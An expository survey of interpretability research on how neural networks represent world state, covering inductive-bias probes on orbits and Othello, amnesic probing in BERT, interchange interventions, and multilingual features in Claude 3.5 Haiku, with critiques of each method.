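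$$\text{R-IB} = P(\text{same prediction} \mid \text{same state})$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P(\text{same prediction} \mid \text{different states})$$

In an invented example, the four inputs are a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle, and the state is the input's shape. Each fine-tuning set contains only the red square and the blue circle, with random labels, so the network could extend the labels to the other two inputs by shape or by colour.

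| Network after fine-tuning | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolates by shape | 1 | 0.5 |
| Extrapolates by colour | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gives every picture the same answer | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network that extrapolates by colour gives the blue square the blue circle's label. The two squares therefore get the same label only when both random labels are equal, which is half the time, and the same is true of the circles. Of the four pairs with different shapes, two share a colour and always get matching labels, while the other two match half the time. Labels therefore match in 75% of these pairs on average, which gives a D-IB of 0.25.

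The best D-IB here is 0.5, because two states receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect. Guessing gets the best D-IB and a constant answer gets the best R-IB, so looking at either score alone can be misleading.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. Each sequence lists the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals, with every coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins. On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets stay where they are.

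In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine where they go next. Vafa and colleagues treated these quantities as the state and fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. The network predicted the force vectors poorly, but a simple nearest-neighbour method with access to the true state predicted them well from the same amount of data.

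In a larger experiment, Vafa and colleagues used force magnitudes from 10,000 simulated systems. They applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of the network's predictions. Newton's law is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$. The search returned a different formula for each sample, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five did not contain the distance $r$. When they applied the search to the nearest-neighbour predictions instead, it found Newton's law every time.

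Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. If its errors are irregular, the search will find different accidental patterns in each sample and, because it is allowed to use sines and cosines, will express them in nested cosines. The results show that no simple law describes the predictions, but not that the network applies several laws.

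### Boards and legal moves

Two other tasks have a state that researchers can list exactly. In the lattice task, an agent on a line of up to five positions moves left or right or stays put, and the network receives only the sequence of moves. In Othello, the network receives only the square each player chose, and the state is the resulting board. Vafa and colleagues pretrained five architectures to predict the next move, including Mamba and Mamba-2, two newer alternatives to the transformer. In Othello, each network's top-ranked move was legal at least 99% of the time.

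The table gives R-IB and D-IB for these networks. "Untrained" networks started fine-tuning from random weights. The last column shows the accuracy of both versions after fine-tuning on a real function of the Othello board, namely which colour has more pieces.

| Architecture | Lattice, pretrained | Othello, pretrained | Othello, untrained | More pieces: pretrained / untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
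| Simple recurrent network | 0.574, 0.803 | 0.632, 0.797 | 0.228, 0.990 | 79.2% / 75.5% |
| LSTM | 0.782, 0.921 | 0.563, 0.610 | 0.438, 0.681 | 90.1% / 78.6% |
| Transformer | 0.483, 0.677 | 0.703, 0.624 | 0.708, 0.843 | 95.6% / 75.4% |
| Mamba | 0.571, 0.866 | 0.682, 0.728 | 0.303, 0.929 | 93.7% / 81.6% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617, 0.864 | 0.653, 0.694 | 0.468, 0.896 | 97.0% / 82.1% |

The LSTM does best on the lattice and the transformer does worst. In Othello, the transformer has the highest R-IB of the pretrained networks but one of the lowest D-IBs, so no architecture leads on both tasks.

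To find out what the networks use instead of the full state, Vafa and colleagues divided pairs of different boards into those with the same legal next moves and those with different ones. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the rest, and all the other architectures showed a gap in the same direction on both tasks. They also fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, and the incorrect reconstructions often allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. A network trained only to predict the next move may keep just enough of the board to do so. But boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways too, which could account for part of the gap in D-IB.

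The overall scores are harder to interpret. Pretraining leaves the transformer's R-IB in Othello about the same and greatly lowers its D-IB, which suggests that pretraining made it worse. But the pretrained transformer learns to tell which colour has more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% without pretraining. The scores don't reflect this gain, which could come partly from weights that are easier to train.

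Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive-bias scores transfer better to functions of the board. They summarise the scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which should be high for a good network, and report the size but not the sign of its correlation with performance on three such functions. Recalculating from their published scores for all ten Othello networks closely reproduces the sizes of the correlations with accuracy, at 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but all three are negative, meaning that networks with a higher summary score transferred worse.

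This may be because some untrained networks give nearly random answers, which raises their D-IB and therefore their summary score, as in the random-guessing row of the invented example. The untrained simple recurrent network has a summary score of about 23, while all the others are below 5. The correlations remain negative when that network is excluded, so the summary score is unsuitable for ranking networks. The comparison between boards with the same and different legal moves doesn't have this problem, because both numbers come from the same network.

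### Replies to the orbital experiment

A poor score may come from the fine-tuning. For the Othello transformer, increasing the number of fine-tuning examples from 10 to 500 raised D-IB from 0.363 to 0.853 and lowered R-IB from 0.862 to 0.578. The number of training steps mattered much less. Scores from experiments with different amounts of fine-tuning data are therefore not comparable.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. It repeats the solar-system test and compares fine-tuning with a probe on the frozen network. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions correlated at about −0.9 with the true force, as if the sun pushed the planet away. The probe's correlation was above 0.85 on the planets where fine-tuning had failed in this way. The probe was less reliable for Venus and Uranus. For Uranus, its correlation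 was about 0.8, but its predicted forces were wrong by about 70% on average.

The paper concludes that the network contains the correct physical model. But the frozen probe shows only that the force can be read from the network, not that the network uses it to predict orbits. It may not even show that the network computed the force. Jupiter's orbit is almost circular, so the force vector is close to a fixed negative multiple of the planet's position, and a linear probe could recover most of it from the coordinates alone. A probe on the raw coordinates would show how much the network adds.

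The network may also have had no reason to represent forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simple elliptical orbits, using exact coordinates instead of bins, and varied how many past positions the transformers received. With 100 positions, a linear probe read the parameters of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 but the force with only about 0.9. With two positions, the probe read the force better than the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force. The transformers with the longer context also predicted orbits more accurately. Fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it is enough for this task, and Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which needs no forces. A network could therefore score low for Newtonian state and still have a different, coherent way of predicting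 orbits. Liu and colleagues also rely on linear probes, so they haven't shown that their transformers compute with either the ellipse or the force.

They also found a problem with the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with an unrelated random vector, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of position from these vectors had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A network that represents position this roughly would struggle to calculate distances, let alone forces.

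Network size could matter as well. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the orbits of five planets and about 2% of the force magnitudes, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the remaining magnitudes were poor. This is weak evidence about larger networks in general, because the test was small and used examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning.

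### Removing a property

The inductive bias probe measures what a network uses on new tasks, which may differ from what it uses on the task it was trained for. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that a linear probe could read the contents of each square from an Othello transformer with 99.4% accuracy. When the probe's directions were removed and a new probe was trained, accuracy fell to 33%, the chance level for three possible contents, so that layer apparently held no second linear copy of the board. The paper also cites earlier work which found that this representation of the board causally affects the network's behaviour. A network could therefore use the board to choose legal moves and still fail to base its generalizations on the board in a new task.

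Researchers can measure such effects by removing a property from the activations and observing the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model from 2018. Like Ying and colleagues in their erasure experiment, they repeatedly trained a linear probe, here to predict a property such as part of speech, and removed the directions it used. They continued until no probe did meaningfully better than always giving the most common answer. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

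Any change to the activations can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows four of the six properties they tested. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
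|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |

The clearest result is for part of speech. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy by about 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by about 4. Probes could also read phrase boundaries easily, but removing those did not reduce BERT's accuracy. For grammatical relations, the random control did almost as much damage as the real removal, because both removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, although six is a small sample.

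Removing a property can also remove others that correlate with it. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

If removing linearly encoded information has no effect, this shows only that later computation doesn't depend on it. Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries just before the output, and suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. The result also depended on the task. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, as it did in training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%.

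To apply this method to transfer, researchers can identify the directions in one domain, remove them in another and measure behaviour there. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) does something similar in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Removing only the features that respond in many languages reduced the accuracy of classifiers for concepts such as number and tense to near chance in each language. That result concerns what classifiers can read from the model, while the evidence on whether the model uses the shared features comes from a translation task, in which changing them changed its output.

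### Swapping activations between domains

Removal shows that a network needs something, while an *interchange intervention* tests a more specific prediction about what a set of activations represents. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) credits the method to work by Geiger and colleagues in 2020 and 2021. Researchers run the network on a *base* input and a *donor* input, then run the base again with some activations set to their values from the donor run. If those activations encode shape, the network should produce the output for the base figure with the donor's shape.

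*PLOT* (2026) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the fraction of input pairs for which the output matches the prediction. When a variable is spread over many units, researchers rotate the activations into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates, and rotate back.

A test of a claim about transfer should take the base and the donor from different domains. Suppose the network represents the coloured figures as $(sc,\ c)$ and recovers shape by multiplying the two coordinates. To test whether the first coordinate encodes shape, researchers replace its value in the base with its value in the donor. Every swap works as predicted when both pictures are the same colour, but every swap between colours fails. For example, if the donor is a red square and the base is a blue circle, the first coordinate is 1 in both, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs "circle"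 instead of "square". The network therefore uses the first coordinate in both domains, but that coordinate encodes shape differently in each.

The choice of pairs affects the score. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. If squares and circles are equally common, half of all random pairs have the same shape, and swapping an irrelevant activation between them still produces the predicted output. An accuracy of 50% would then be no evidence that the activation is relevant, so researchers should separately report accuracy on pairs for which the output ought to change.

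### Features shared between languages

Different languages suit such swaps because they share meaning but often no words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, completes a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, built from 30 million *features*, which are units that are rarely active and often have a recognisable meaning. They then traced which features influenced the answer.

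In the parts of the computation identified as multilingual, 20 of 27 features were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. Counting active features therefore gives a higher estimate of sharing than counting influential ones.

To test the diagrams, the researchers changed features in the original model. They suppressed the "opposite" features and activated "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the answer's language but not its meaning. These results are much stronger evidence of a shared code than a transferred probe would be, because features found in English had the predicted effect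 on French and Chinese answers.

The synonym features had to be six times as active as in the prompt they came from, and the intervention started to work only at about four times their original activity. A strict interchange intervention, which copies activations at their original strength, would therefore have failed. The extra strength may be needed because the chosen features carry only part of the instruction and the rest of the model still pushes the output toward an opposite.

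Lindsey and colleagues also measured how general the sharing is by dividing the number of features active in both a paragraph and its translation by the number active in either, and comparing the result with that for unrelated paragraphs. Features in the middle layers were shared much more than those in the first and last layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did, especially when the languages had different alphabets. English still had a special role, since the multilingual features had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages.

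Lindsey and colleagues selected these examples from their successes, and they estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their diagrams also leave out how the model computes where to attend, which is part of how "opposite" turns "small" into "large". Some of their measurements are bound to agree with the diagrams because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so they treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

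Later work partly confirms this. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examines models trained with different proportions of English and finds shared representations even when no language dominates the training data. But shared features do not guarantee equal performance. *Bridging the Language Gap*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, starts from the observation that models can answer a question in English that requires several facts and fail on the same question in another language.

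### Activations outside normal use

An intervention can also produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. For example, suppose a network has three activations $(a, b, e)$, where $a$ and $e$ both equal the shape $s$ and $b$ is always zero. The output is "square" if $e + 3b$ is positive and "circle" if it is negative, so only $e$ affects the output in normal use.

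Suppose researchers swap the component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ because a probe can read shape from it. The base is a circle, $(-1, 0, -1)$, and the donor is a square, $(1, 0, 1)$. The swap changes the base to $(0, 1, -1)$. Now $e + 3b = 2$, so the answer changes to "square", as predicted. The reverse swap also works, and interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. Yet the network never uses $a$, and $b$ is zero and carries no information until the intervention changes it.

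Swapping $a$ and $b$ separately would reveal the problem, since neither swap has any effect. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions that use values the model itself produces. This would rule out sixfold activation but still allow combinations of donor and base values that never otherwise occur. Researchers can check whether the altered activations lie within the range seen on ordinary inputs and whether the intervention works at normal strength.

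Tests that edit activations also need a random control. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) edits a network's activations along the direction from which a probe reads the state, and compares the effect with that of an equally large edit in a random direction. The comparison shows whether the direction matters more than the size of the change. The control would not have exposed the fault in the three-activation example, because most random directions have a smaller effect on $b$ than the chosen one.

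A successful swap also doesn't establish which concept the activations represent. If every donor is a test in benchmark format and every base is a casual request, the swap transfers format along with evaluation, so researchers have to choose pairs that separate the two, as they do for probes.
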